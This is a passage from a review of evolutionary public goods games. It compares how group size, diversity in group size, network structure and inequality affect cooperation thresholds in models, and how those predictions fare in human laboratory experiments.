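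When simulations started from prepared clusters of each strategy, cooperation declined steadily in groups of five (r/G = 0.7), but in groups of 445 (r/G = 0.6) it rose substantially before falling to zero. Researchers usually see the opposite pattern, in which cooperators decline first and recover once they have formed clusters. A short simulation of large groups could therefore overstate how well cooperation survives.

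Szolnoki and Perc conclude that cooperation benefits when players earn payoffs from people whose strategies they cannot copy. As a check, they counted only the payoff from the group centred on each player. With this change, when players could copy anyone in any of their groups, the threshold fell only until groups reached a certain size, then rose again.

### Less per member, more in total

Szolnoki and Perc write that large groups are better suited to unfavourable conditions, with a small r. This is true of r/G but not of r. Their snapshots of the lattice use r/G = 0.74 for groups of five and 0.24 for groups of 301, both somewhat too low for cooperators to survive. On other measures, the larger groups look much more demanding:

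| | G = 5 | G = 301 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| r/G | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| r | 3.7 | 72 |
| Contributor's net loss per unit | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| Benefit to others per unit of net loss | 11 | 95 |

In groups of five, cooperators survive once each contributed unit produces slightly more than 3.7 units for the group (r > 3.7). In groups of 301, even r = 72 is not enough. If r stayed at 4 while group size (G) grew from five to 301, each member's share of the return on a contributed unit (r/G) would fall to 0.013 and cooperators could not survive.

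Which comparison is more useful depends on the good. If more people can enjoy the good without reducing anyone else's benefit, r grows with group size, and the lattice results suggest that large groups can sustain cooperation even if each member gains little from a contribution. If the members divide a fixed yield, such as a catch of fish, r stays the same and large groups are bad at sustaining cooperation.

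### Thresholds on hypergraphs

A later analysis seems to contradict the lattice result. In May 2026, Sheng and colleagues modelled players who each belong to k groups of size G and copy members of those groups under death-birth updating, and calculated when weak selection favours cooperation. They report that the threshold for r is higher in groups of three than in pairs and conclude that larger groups create a stronger dilemma.

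For the linear game, the threshold for both sizes is

r = Gk/(k + 1).

Another of their results gives the same formula for groups of any size. They prove that in donation games within groups, selection favours cooperation if b/c > k, where b is the benefit to each of the other members and c is the donor's cost. In the public goods game, b is r/G and c is 1 − r/G, so the condition becomes r/G > k/(k + 1). With k = 4 groups per player, the threshold for r is 1.6 in pairs, 8 in groups of ten and about 241 in groups of 301, but the threshold for r/G is always 0.8.

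This is because cooperators in this kind of population have, on average, exactly one more cooperating co-player than defectors do across their other k − 1 groups, regardless of group size. The r/G they gain from that co-player has to offset a net loss of 1 − r/G in each of the k groups.

The required r rises with group size in both studies, but the required r/G falls on the lattice and stays constant on these hypergraphs.

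The number of groups per player grows with G on the lattice and stays fixed on the hypergraphs, but this difference cannot explain the gap. If k equals G in the formula, the required r/G rises with group size, from 0.83 at G = 5 to almost 1 at G = 301. The earlier formula from Li and colleagues for groups made up of a player and their neighbours also gives a rising r/G.

A more likely explanation is that strong selection on a lattice creates large, solid territories of cooperators. A cooperator at the edge of a territory can have about 17 more contributors in each of its groups than the defector next to it, compared with one extra co-player in total on the hypergraphs. The studies also test different outcomes. The lattice study tests whether cooperators survive, while the hypergraph study tests whether a single cooperator has a better than neutral chance of taking over. Simulations with strong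 selection on the hypergraphs would help to distinguish between these explanations.

The copying rule also affects how the required r/G changes with group size. On very similar hypergraphs, group-biased copying makes the required r/G fall as groups grow, so a constant r/G is not a general property of hypergraphs.

Curved returns can also change the direction in which r/G moves. In populations where each player belongs to very many groups, the formulas from Sheng and colleagues give these thresholds:

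| Value of each contribution relative to the one before (ω) | Lowest r, pairs | Lowest r, groups of three | Lowest r/G, pairs | Lowest r/G, groups of three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.40 | 4.24 | 1.20 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.71 | 2.18 | 0.86 | 0.73 |

With synergy, the larger group needs a higher r but a lower r/G. Sheng and colleagues write that the threshold for r is higher in groups of three than in pairs whatever the shape of the returns, but by their own formulas it is lower when ω is above about 2.3.

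### Repeated games and memory

In the models so far, players could not respond to what others had done in earlier rounds. When the same players meet repeatedly, they can punish a defector by withholding their own contributions. In *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation*, Stewart and Plotkin (2016) examined how well this works in groups of different sizes.

In Stewart and Plotkin's model, members of a group play the public goods game repeatedly. A player with a memory of m rounds knows how often they and the others cooperated in those rounds, and their strategy sets the probability of cooperating after each possible history. A strategy is called cooperative if everyone keeps cooperating when all players use it, and robust if selection does not favour any other strategy that appears in the population. Stewart and Plotkin then ask what fraction of cooperative strategies is robust,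 and do the same for strategies that lead everyone to defect. A population drifts from one strategy to another over time, and it spends longer in whichever state, cooperation or defection, has more strategies that are robust.

As groups grow, robust cooperative strategies become rarer and robust defecting strategies more common. Stewart and Plotkin checked their calculations by drawing a million random strategies of each kind and testing them against 100,000 random competitors.

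In larger groups, the temptation to defect in a single round is greater and punishment is less effective. The temptation grows because r is held constant. With r = 1.2, a player who stops contributing gains 0.4 in a pair and 0.88 in a group of ten. If r grew with the group so that r/G stayed constant, the temptation would stay the same, and only the weaker punishment would remain as an obstacle to cooperation.

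Longer memories, by contrast, make cooperation more robust because they let players detect and punish someone who defects only occasionally. Defectors could also use longer memories to punish an occasional cooperator, but this has little effect because they are already defecting.

In another set of simulations, memory length could evolve too. The population had ten players, r was 1.2 and everyone started with a memory of one round. When they played in pairs, memories quickly became longer, cooperators replaced defectors and the average payoff rose five- to tenfold. When all ten played in one group, memories reached only two rounds in 50,000 generations and defectors stayed in the majority.

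No competitor can invade a robust strategy, however long its memory, so long memory offers no direct advantage against one. Long memory spreads because it makes strategies better at replacing those that are not robust. In pairs, an intermediate memory length evolved even when remembering was costly.

The contrast between pairs and groups of ten overstates the effect of group size alone, because the larger group contains the entire population. A defector in that group always earns more than the cooperators it competes with, as in the one-group populations that Foster and colleagues studied. Stewart and Plotkin show that when the group includes everyone, only strategies resembling tit-for-tat, which answers defection with defection, can be robust, and occasional mistakes destabilise the cooperation these strategies produce. If the population is much larger than the group, robust cooperative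 strategies exist at every group size, as long as players punish defectors strongly enough.

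## What happens when groups differ in size

When a population contains groups of several sizes, there is no single G for r to exceed. In a well-mixed population playing the linear game, a player in a group of size G gets back r/G for each unit they contribute. Suppose cooperators and defectors are equally likely to be in a group of any given size, and that players do not change strategy with the size of their group. Cooperators then earn more than defectors on average if

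r × (average of 1/G over all players) > 1.

If half the players are in groups of two and half are in groups of eight, the average of 1/G is (1/2 + 1/8)/2 = 0.3125. The threshold is therefore r = 1/0.3125 = 3.2, even though the average group size, averaged over players, is five. At r = 4, a contributor gains 1 unit in a group of two and loses 0.5 in a group of eight, an average gain of 0.25.

If there are instead equally many groups of each size, 80% of the players are in the large ones, so the average of 1/G over players falls to 0.2 and the threshold returns to 5. For any mixture of sizes, the threshold is the average group size, counting each group once. This is because the values of 1/G for the G players in a group add up to 1, so the average over all players is the number of groups divided by the number of players, and the threshold is the inverse of that average.

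| Population | Average size, counting groups | Average size, counting players | Lowest r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All groups have 5 players | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Half the players in groups of 2, half in groups of 8 | 3.2 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Equally many groups of 2 and 8 | 5 | 6.8 | 5 |

In *Variability in group size and the evolution of collective action*, Peña and Nöldeke (2016) state that the average group size that players experience equals the average size across groups plus the ratio of the variance to that average. Diversity in group size therefore lowers the threshold if the average size that players experience stays the same, but has no effect if the numbers of players and groups stay the same.

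Even in the favourable case, r has to exceed the size of the smallest groups, because otherwise contributing loses money in every group and therefore on average. Diversity in group size has no effect if r grows in proportion to group size, because r/G is then the same in every group.

### Curved returns and volunteers

Peña (2011), in *Group-Size Diversity in Public Goods Games*, kept the average group size constant, counting each group once. The linear game was unaffected, but diversity always helped cooperation when contributions weakened or reinforced one another. Two of the earlier examples show the size of the effect:

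| Game | All groups of 5 | Equally many groups of 2 and 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discounting (r = 6, ω = 0.8): cooperators in the stable mixture | 22% | 24% |
| Synergy (r = 3, ω = 1.5): cooperators needed before they can spread | 27% | 24% |

The reason is Jensen's inequality, a general fact about averages. When a fraction x of the population cooperates, a player's contribution adds on average r(1 − x + ωx)^(G−1) to the group's pool. Plotted against group size G, this curve bends upwards, so its average over small and large groups is higher than its value at the average size. With discounting, contributions gain more value in small groups than they lose in large ones, and with synergy the reverse is true.

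Peña compared three distributions of group size, each with an average of 5 and sizes from 2 to 100. The most skewed was close to a power law. In one of his examples of synergy, ω is 1.5, which makes the last contribution in a fully cooperative group of 100 worth about 10^17 times as much as the first. A few very large groups can then dominate the average, so the result for synergy is much more convincing when sizes vary moderately.

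In the volunteer's dilemma, where one contributor is enough, diversity can raise or lower the stable share of volunteers, depending on the ratio of the cost to the benefit, c/b:

| Population | Volunteers, c/b = 0.05 | Volunteers, c/b = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All groups have 5 players | 53% | 20% |
| Half the players in groups of 2, half in groups of 8 | 90% | 29% |
| Equally many groups of 2 and 8 | 75% | 16% |

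When there are equally many groups of each size, diversity in group size increases volunteering if the cost-to-benefit ratio (c/b) is low and reduces it if the ratio is high. Peña found the same pattern with his distributions and estimated that, for an average group size of five, the effect reverses at about c/b = 0.2.

Peña and Nöldeke explain the reversal by separating two effects. More variation in the sizes that players experience always encourages volunteering if the average experienced size stays the same. But when the average size over groups stays the same, more variation also puts more players in large groups, where others are more likely to volunteer. At c/b = 0.4, the second effect is stronger.

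They prove a more general rule for goods whose benefit to each member depends on the number of contributors but not on group size. Variation in experienced size favours cooperation if the gain from contributing, plotted against the number of other contributors, curves upwards, and hinders it if the gain curves downwards. Variation here means that small and large sizes become more common and those in between less common. Variance alone does not determine the outcome. In one example, two populations have an average experienced size of 4 and a variance of 2.4, but one settles at 57% volunteers and the other at 51%.

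### Dilemmas that exist only in some groups

A game can be a dilemma in a group of eight but not in a pair, so it is unclear when to call it a dilemma for the whole population. Broom, Pattni and Rychtář (2018), in *Generalized Social Dilemmas*, require that defectors do better than cooperators in every mixed group, whatever its size, and that any cooperator in a group of two or more would gain by switching to defection. They also require that adding a defector never benefits anyone, and that replacing a defector with a cooperator never harms the other members.

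By this standard, the linear public goods game is a dilemma at every group size only if r is below 2. Many of the cases in which diversity allows cooperation to survive are not dilemmas in this sense, because some players are in groups where they get back at least as much from their own contribution as they put in.

Broom and colleagues then varied the spread of group sizes while keeping the average number of companions at five. They found that more variation favoured cooperation in games without a minimum number of contributors. In the linear game, their formulas give the thresholds in the third column below. The last column shows what the thresholds would be if players without companions took no part in the game:

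| Variance in the number of companions | Players who are alone | Lowest r | Lowest r without lone players |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | none | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 5.03 | 5.18 |
| 10 | 3% | 4.27 | 4.77 |
| 30 | 17% | 2.79 | 4.35 |

Much of the gain at high variance comes from lone players, who get back r for every unit they contribute. This payoff makes sense for an animal that hunts by itself, but not for a good that takes at least two players to produce. Broom and colleagues stress that modelers need to specify what lone players receive when group sizes vary.

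They also studied a version in which contributors receive nothing from their own contributions. Variation in group size then had no effect, and defectors always won. They conclude that this variation can strengthen an existing mechanism for cooperation, here the contributor's return from their own contribution, but is not a separate mechanism.

When the good required a minimum number of contributors and that minimum was below the average group size, more variation in group size made it harder for cooperators to get started. When the minimum was above the average, more variation had no consistent effect. The effect also varied in the Hawk–Dove game, in which players compete for an existing resource instead of producing one.

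### When players choose their groups

All these models set group sizes independently of the players' decisions. In *Freedom to choose between public resources promotes cooperation* (Salahshour, 2021), the sizes change with what the players decide. Random groups of ten form, and each member then joins one of two public goods games with different multiplication factors. Players inherit both their strategy and their preferred game, with rare random changes.

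If all ten played together, cooperators would need r above 10 to survive. But they survived with r at 4.4 in one game and 2.8 in the other, and the numbers of cooperators and defectors rose and fell in cycles. Defectors tended to prefer the game with the higher r, which left the other as a refuge for cooperators. By the averaging rule, if only a fifth of the population prefers a game, contributors there get back more than they put in once r exceeds about 2.2, because few of the ten members choose that game and some players are alone.

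Cooperation was highest when the two factors were similar. Raising only the higher factor could reduce cooperation, because it was then harder for cooperators to make the game with the lower factor more profitable than the other.

### Groups that grow at different rates

Group size can help cooperation in a second way, even if all groups start out equally large. Groups with many cooperators produce more, so they can grow faster and make up a larger part of the population.

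Take two groups of ten, one with eight cooperators and one with two. Let r = 3, and let each player leave a number of offspring equal to 1 plus their payoff:

| | First group | Second group | Both groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperators at the start | 8 of 10 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Offspring per cooperator | 2.4 | 0.6 | |
| Offspring per defector | 3.4 | 1.6 | |
| Cooperators among the offspring | 19.2 of 26 (74%) | 1.2 of 14 (9%) | 20.4 of 40 (51%) |

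The share of cooperators falls in both groups but rises slightly overall, because the first group grows to 26 members and the second only to 14. This is Simpson's paradox again, now across generations. The overall rise requires that productive groups be free to grow. If both groups shrank back to ten members after reproduction, with their composition unchanged, only 41% of the population would be cooperators.

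It also requires the groups to differ enough in composition. Let F be the average share of cooperators in a cooperator's group minus the average share in a defector's group, counting the player in both cases. Cooperators increase overall if r × F is above 1. With two groups of ten, this gives:

| Cooperators in the two groups | F | Lowest r |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 and 4 | 0.04 | 25 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.16 | 6.25 |
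| 8 and 2 | 0.36 | 2.78 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.64 | 1.56 |

In a large population that forms groups of size G at random, F is 1/G on average, so r must again exceed G. Growth therefore helps cooperation at lower r only if something keeps groups more different from one another than chance would make them.

Killingback, Bieri and Flatt (2006) modelled groups that can differ in size in *Evolution in group-structured populations can resolve the tragedy of the commons*. Players play the public goods game within separate groups and reproduce according to their payoffs. Most offspring stay in their birth group, while a few migrate to others. Productive groups can grow while others shrink. Cooperation can evolve in this model without punishment, reciprocity or the option of leaving the game.

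Limited migration helps cooperators by preserving the differences between groups. If all offspring mixed and formed new groups of ten at random, F would fall to about 0.1, and cooperators would need r above 10. But cooperation doesn't last if groups are completely isolated. If the two groups in the example keep growing without migration, the overall share of cooperators rises to 53% after two generations, then falls to 51% after three and 43% after four. By then almost everyone belongs to the first group, where defectors are taking over. Cooperation can last only if new groups with many cooperators keep appearing, for example when a few migrants settle in a group that has become very small.

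Killingback and colleagues argued that kin selection, in which help evolves because it goes to relatives, could not fully explain their result. A reply, *Detecting kin selection at work using inclusive fitness*, shows that the model fits within inclusive fitness theory, which weights a behaviour's effects on others by their relatedness to the actor. F in the example measures this relatedness. When offspring stay at home, group members tend to share ancestors and therefore strategies, which keeps F above its chance level. The reply disputes only the explanation for why cooperation evolves in the model.

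The first route requires some groups to be small enough that contributing raises a player's own payoff. The second works even if contributing lowers that payoff in every group, as in the example, where r/G is 0.3.

### Neighbourhoods of cells

Microbes and tumour cells share substances with cells close enough to absorb them, so group size depends on how far the substances spread. *Neighborhood size-effects shape growing population dynamics in evolutionary public goods games* (Kimmel, Gerlee and colleagues, 2019) models a growing population in which the benefit follows an S-shaped curve. Each additional producer raises the benefit by more than the last when producers are rare, and by less when they are common.

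Small neighbourhoods favoured producers and large ones favoured free-riders. At intermediate sizes, the shape of the curve determined whether the two types coexisted or the winner depended on the starting mixture. A population could also stay in its current state after the neighbourhood size changed. If free-riders have taken over in large neighbourhoods, returning to a size at which producers previously persisted may not bring them back.

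Kimmel and colleagues fitted the model to an earlier experiment with pancreatic tumour cells, some of which produced a growth factor that others could use. With a moderate supply of nutrients from outside, the fitted model predicts that producers die out if they start below about 24% of the population and otherwise settle at about 78%. The experiment had not measured how far the growth factor spreads, so they tried neighbourhoods of 4 to 40 cells, and the predicted percentages depend on that range.

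They varied neighbourhood size by scattering the cells at random among compartments, letting the cells grow, and then pooling and scattering them again. More compartments meant smaller neighbourhoods. As the number of compartments rose, the population either switched abruptly from free-riders to producers or passed through a range where both survived, depending on the benefit curve.

Kimmel and colleagues conclude that random variation in neighbourhood size favours coexistence. The evidence for this is limited, since the same benefit curves also allow coexistence when all neighbourhoods are the same size. A calculation that gave every compartment the average number of cells also reproduced the general trend in how many compartments producers needed, so the average size seems to explain much of the result.

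Coexistence became more likely when producers shared among few cells and free-riders drew on many. Each type could then invade a population of the other, producers because they kept more of their own product and free-riders because they had access to so many producers. Kimmel and colleagues note that this difference in neighbourhood size is hard to justify for a substance that spreads evenly in all directions, but could occur in a solid tumour with an irregular structure.

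### When larger groups are more productive

Most models with groups of different sizes give every group the same r. Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2022), in *Group-size dependent synergy in heterogeneous populations*, instead let r rise with group size up to 11 players and kept it constant for larger groups. The increase could be fast at first, linear, or concentrated near the upper end. They simulated 5,000 players on random networks, where each player had six neighbours on average and formed a group with all of them.

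Lee and colleagues kept the average factor over all groups the same in every version to make the comparison fair. By the averaging rule at the start of this section, this also keeps a contributor's average return the same. In a well-mixed population with these groups, the threshold for the average factor would be 7 in every version, so any difference between the versions must come from the network.

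All three versions led to more cooperation than a uniform factor. The gain was largest when the factor rose mainly near the upper end, where cooperators survived at almost half the average factor they needed in the uniform case. Two of the settings that Lee and colleagues used show how differently the versions treat small and large groups:

| Group size | Return per unit contributed, uniform factor (average 5.11) | Return per unit contributed, factor rising mainly near the upper end (average 3.51) |
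| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.70 | 0.12 |
| 7 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| 11 | 0.46 | 0.79 |

When the factor is uniform, groups of three face no dilemma and cooperation is highest in small groups. When the factor rises with group size, large groups face the mildest dilemma and cooperate the most. Lee and colleagues attribute the overall gain in cooperation to the added support for large groups, which are the most vulnerable to defectors under a uniform factor, while small groups can sustain some cooperation with less support.

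The comparison gives the rising factor one advantage, because large groups have more members and so receive more contributions than small ones. At the same average over groups, a unit contributed therefore produces about a quarter more in total when the factor rises mainly near the upper end. This extra output may explain part of the improvement, but it seems too small to explain why the threshold is almost halved.

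On scale-free networks the gain was smaller, and it disappeared when the factor rose quickly at first. Large groups in these networks already cooperate more than small ones under a uniform factor, because they form around influential hubs. When Lee and colleagues instead made small groups more productive on the random networks, cooperation rose slightly at low average factors and fell at high ones.

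## What experiments with people show

Experiments with people can test the models' predictions about both group size and inequality. In a typical laboratory public goods game, participants receive tokens each round, decide how many to put into a shared pool, and are paid according to their earnings.

### Large groups with a constant return per member

Economists long expected free-riding to get worse as groups grow. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, found that larger groups did worse when r/G fell with group size, but the number of members had no effect of its own. They compared only groups of four and ten, so critics could object that ten people are still a small group.

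Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, added groups of 40 and 100. They ran 87 experiments with 1,908 students from economics classes. Each student had 50 tokens in each of ten rounds. A token was worth one cent if the student kept it, and r/G cents to every member of the group if the student contributed it.

Paying 100 people in cash is expensive, so in 77 of the experiments students earned extra credit instead, up to three points on a course grade out of 100, and each round lasted several days. In the other ten, students played for cash in a single session.

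When r/G was 0.30, groups of 40 and 100 contributed a larger share of their tokens than groups of four and ten. When r/G was 0.75, group size made no discernible difference to contributions. Raising r/G from 0.30 to 0.75 increased contributions in the small groups but not in the large ones.

Missed rounds complicate the extra-credit results because students who did not log in counted as contributing nothing. In groups of four with r/G at 0.30, up to 60% of decisions in the later rounds were missing, compared with 35–45% in groups of 100. But missed rounds cannot explain the whole difference between small and large groups. In three cash experiments, 40 students played in one session with r/G at 0.30, earning about $20 each, and contributed more than the groups of 40 playing for credit. Small groups in the earlier cash experiments had contributed about as little as small groups playing for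 credit.

### What a contribution does for the others

Isaac and colleagues also ran groups of 40 with r/G at only 0.03, and contributions fell to the low levels of small groups with r/G at 0.30. Their nine combinations of group size and return can be sorted by how much a contributor gives to others per unit of their own net loss, which is (r/G)(G − 1)/(1 − r/G):

| Group size | r/G | r | Benefit to others per unit of net loss | Contributions |
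| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 0.03 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Low |
| 4 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 1.3 | Low |
| 10 | 0.30 | 3 | 3.9 | Low |
| 4 | 0.75 | 3 | 9 | High |
| 40 | 0.30 | 12 | 17 | High |
| 10 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 27 | High |
| 100 | 0.30 | 30 | 42 | High |
| 40 | 0.75 | 30 | 117 | High |
| 100 | 0.75 | 75 | 297 | High |

The benefit to others per unit of loss separates the low contributions from the high ones, with the dividing line somewhere between 4 and 9. Above that line, more benefit seems to make little difference. Neither r nor r/G separates them, since r = 3 and r/G = 0.30 each appear in both categories. This pattern was found after the fact in nine conditions, so it needs a new test, but it suggests that people care how much their contribution benefits the group as well as how much it costs them.

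Imitators in a well-mixed population would not respond this way, because their behavior depends only on r/G. Isaac and colleagues also discuss a model by Miller and Andreoni, based on replicator dynamics, in which contributions depend on r alone. It predicts the same path of contributions for groups of four with r/G at 0.75 and groups of ten with r/G at 0.30, since r is 3 in both. In the experiments, the groups of four consistently contributed more.

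### When the total benefit stays the same

Barcelo and Capraro (2014), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, tested how group size affects cooperation in two online games that people played only once. Participants received $0.30 for taking part and another $0.10 to keep or give. Those who misunderstood the rules could not play.

In the public goods game, r/G was 0.5. In the many-player Prisoner's Dilemma, giving up 10 cents produced 30 cents, which the other players shared equally.

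| Game | Group size | Participants | Result | Benefit to others per unit of net loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public goods game | 4 | 62 | Average contribution 39% | 3 |
| Public goods game | 40 | 66 | Average contribution 69% | 39 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 75 | 41% cooperated | 3 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 11 | 78 | 26% cooperated | 3 |

In the public goods game, the benefit to others grew with group size, and contributions rose. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the cost and the total benefit to others stayed the same, but each recipient in the larger group got 3 cents instead of 30, and cooperation fell. Barcelo and Capraro infer that group size by itself reduces cooperation, and that larger groups cooperate more only when a contribution also produces more. The evidence for the negative effect is weaker (p = 0.04, against p = 0.0002 for the positive one), and it comes from comparing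 pairs with groups of eleven. People may treat a single partner differently from a group of any size, so comparing groups of, say, five and fifty would be useful.

Two well-known theories of what people care about each fit only one of the two results. If players dislike unequal payoffs, cooperation should fall with group size in the Prisoner's Dilemma but stay constant in the public goods game. If players care about the group's total payoff, cooperation should rise with group size in the public goods game but stay constant in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A theory that combines the two motives fits both.

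Barcelo and Capraro mention that the positive effect agrees with the lattice simulations by Szolnoki and Perc. But the effect does not support the lattice explanation, because people who play once have nobody to copy and no time to form clusters.

### The same people in groups of different sizes

Most experiments put different people in small and large groups. In *Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games*, Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez (2019) had the same people play in groups of 5 to 40. They recruited 200 Spanish volunteers for eight online sessions, one every two weeks. Participants did not learn the results of any session until the end of the experiment. Those who finished earned 8 euros on average, and the top-scoring quarter entered a draw for 50 euros.

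Cooperating cost 10 points and gave every member of the group 5, including the cooperator, so r/G was 0.5 up to a limit of 10 contributors in one version and 20 in the other. Contributions beyond the limit added nothing. In an earlier experiment with such a limit, cooperation was highest in medium-sized groups, and Pereda and colleagues expected the same result.

Cooperation rose slightly with group size, and the limit made no difference. The estimate implies that the odds of cooperating were about 1.8 times as high in groups of 40 as in groups of five, which would be the case if cooperation rose from 20% to 31%, for example. About half the participants never cooperated and about a tenth always did, so the effect comes from the minority who cooperated only some of the time.

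The limit may have had no effect because groups seldom came near it. In groups of 30, about a fifth of participants cooperated, or roughly six people per group. The game is then much like one with a constant r/G, and the result agrees with that of Barcelo and Capraro's public goods game.

However, everyone played in groups of 40 first and groups of five last, so a decline in cooperation over time would look like a benefit of large groups. Withholding the results limits what people can learn between sessions, but they may still lose patience or think the game through. Playing the group sizes in random order would have solved this problem. Only 107 of the 200 volunteers made every decision, but Pereda and colleagues found no sign that those who left had cooperated more or less than the others.

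Much of the disagreement about group size, but not all of it, therefore comes from differences in what experimenters hold constant. Pereda and colleagues cite work on small groups by Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton, in which group size had no effect on cooperation when r/G was low and reduced it when r/G was high. A rule based on the benefit to others would not predict this pattern. A meta-analysis of 27 public goods experiments found that group size had a mild positive effect on cooperation overall.

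### A scale-free network against a lattice

The most direct test of the network models of inequality between players is a pairwise game. In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues (2012) had 1,229 students aged 17 and 18 play it simultaneously from 42 Spanish schools. They put 625 on a square lattice and 604 on a scale-free network, where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours.

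In each round, students chose one action to use with all their neighbours. Two cooperators earned 7 units each, a defector earned 10 from a cooperator, and anyone facing a defector earned nothing. This is the weak Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 1.43, for which simulations on scale-free networks predict high cooperation. The students played 51 rounds with fixed neighbours and then 59 rounds with new neighbours each round. Their total earnings ranged from about 2.50 to 40.50 euros.

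Cooperation changed in almost the same way on both networks. It started near 60%, dropped quickly to about 40% and then fell slowly to about 30%. When neighbours changed every round, cooperation was low from the start. Players with many neighbours did not cooperate significantly more or less than others, though there were too few of them for a precise estimate.

This result alone does not refute the hub mechanism, because the software hid the advantage of hubs. After each round, it showed each student their neighbours' earnings, scaled to that student's own number of neighbours. If a neighbour had earned 10 units from two links, a student with five links saw 25 units. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues did this so that nobody could work out how many neighbours others had.

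Players in this experiment therefore saw, in effect, average payoffs per link. In simulations with averaged payoffs, cooperators barely survive on scale-free networks at the same temptation to defect, so even players who imitated perfectly might have cooperated little. The largest hub also had only 16 neighbours, while hubs in the simulations often have 100 or more.

### Whether people copy the better paid

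The students' individual decisions are stronger evidence against the models. If they had copied successful neighbours, a large difference in displayed payoffs between cooperating and defecting neighbours should have predicted their next move. It did not. Their choices depended on what their neighbours had done and on what they had done themselves, as the fitted probabilities of cooperating show:

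| Network and player's previous action | No neighbour cooperated | All neighbours cooperated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lattice, cooperated | 46% | 58% |
| Lattice, defected | 35% | 20% |
| Scale-free network, cooperated | 48% | 60% |
| Scale-free network, defected | 31% | 28% |

People who have just cooperated are more likely to cooperate again if their neighbours cooperated too. Cooperative neighbours don't make people who have just defected more likely to cooperate, and these people may even take advantage of them. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues call this pattern moody conditional cooperation. Some players cooperate or defect almost regardless of what others do.

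*Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* (Grujić, Fosco and colleagues, 2010) had already reported moody behaviour in a smaller lattice experiment. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) put the observed strategies into a model and predicted that population structure would neither help nor hinder cooperation. The large experiment then confirmed this prediction.

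The hub mechanism never starts because these players respond to the proportion of their neighbours who cooperate. To each of them, a hub with 16 neighbours is one neighbour among several, and its larger income gives it no extra influence.

In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) analysed the decisions of 400 people on small lattices, some with fixed neighbours and some with neighbours who changed after each interaction. People updated their choices consistently in both settings, and in a way that did not promote cooperation.

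Researchers disagree about what people do instead. *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) fits the data from the 1,229 students with a model in which people weigh their own gain against conforming to what others do. *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks* (2014) attributes the behaviour to learning. People who learn from their own earnings still respond to payoffs, but they do not copy a rich neighbour's strategy, so this kind of learning would not make the hub mechanism work either.

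People also look ahead, which players in most of the evolutionary models cannot do. Isaac and colleagues had experienced groups of ten play for 40 or 60 rounds with r/G at 0.30. Contributions fell from 57.5% to 6.8% over 40 rounds, and from 51% to 19.2% over 60. The decline was slower when more rounds remained. If contributions depended only on past rounds, they should have fallen at the same speed in both. There was only one 60-round experiment, but contributions also fell faster in ten-round games than in the first ten rounds of the longer games.

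These experiments don't rule out that people sometimes imitate success. A fair test of the hub mechanism would show players their neighbours' total earnings and include much larger hubs. But the experiments give little reason to assume that people follow the Fermi rule or similar imitation rules, and most of the results about inequality in networks depend on such rules.

### Unequal partners in repeated games

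Inequality can affect cooperation through reciprocity. In *Social dilemmas among unequals*, Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues studied repeated public goods games in which players differ in endowment (the income they receive each round) and productivity (the factor that multiplies their contributions).

Consider player i in a group of G, with endowment e and productivity r. Another round follows each round with probability δ. If everyone contributes everything, player i can gain (1 − r/G)e by withholding their endowment once. The harshest response is for the others to stop contributing for good. Full cooperation can therefore last only if, for every player with an endowment,

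δ × (sum of the others' endowments, each multiplied by its owner's productivity)/G ≥ (1 − r/G)e.

The left-hand side measures what the others can take away, and the right-hand side measures the temptation. When one player holds nearly all the endowment, the others have almost nothing to withdraw, so extreme inequality always prevents full cooperation in the model. For example, if two players each have a productivity of 1.6, full cooperation is impossible once one of them has more than 80% of the total, however likely another round is.

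If players differ only in endowment and returns are linear, an equal split of endowments is best. If productivities also differ, the least productive player is the most tempted to withhold each unit, since they get back the least from their own contribution. Giving this player a smaller endowment reduces the temptation and leaves the others with more contributions to withdraw.

Hauser and colleagues consider three players with productivities of 2.9, 1.5 and 1.1. If their endowments are equal, full cooperation requires δ to be at least 0.43. At δ = 0.3, full cooperation is therefore impossible with equal endowments, but it is possible if the players receive about 52%, 26% and 22% of the total endowment.

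In simulations of pairs with unequal shares of the good, full cooperation could still evolve when neither player's share was large enough to remove that player's dilemma.

### Matching endowments to productivity

Hauser and colleagues tested the theory with pairs of people recruited online. Of 436 participants, 406 finished. They earned $1 for taking part and an average bonus of $1.70. Each pair played at least 20 rounds, after which the game continued with probability one half. The table gives the lowest δ at which the condition above allows full cooperation, the share of their endowments that pairs contributed, and the surplus, which is how much their payoffs exceeded their endowments:

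| Treatment | Endowments | Productivities | Lowest δ | Contributed | Surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full equality | 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.25 | 72.2% | 43.3% |
| Unequal endowments | 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.75 | 49.0% | 29.4% |
| Unequal productivity | 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.37 | 72.8% | 43.8% |
| Aligned (richer player more productive) | 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.23 | 73.5% | 55.1% |
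| Misaligned (richer player less productive) | 25 and 75 | 1.9 and 1.3 | Impossible | 45.5% | 23.1% |

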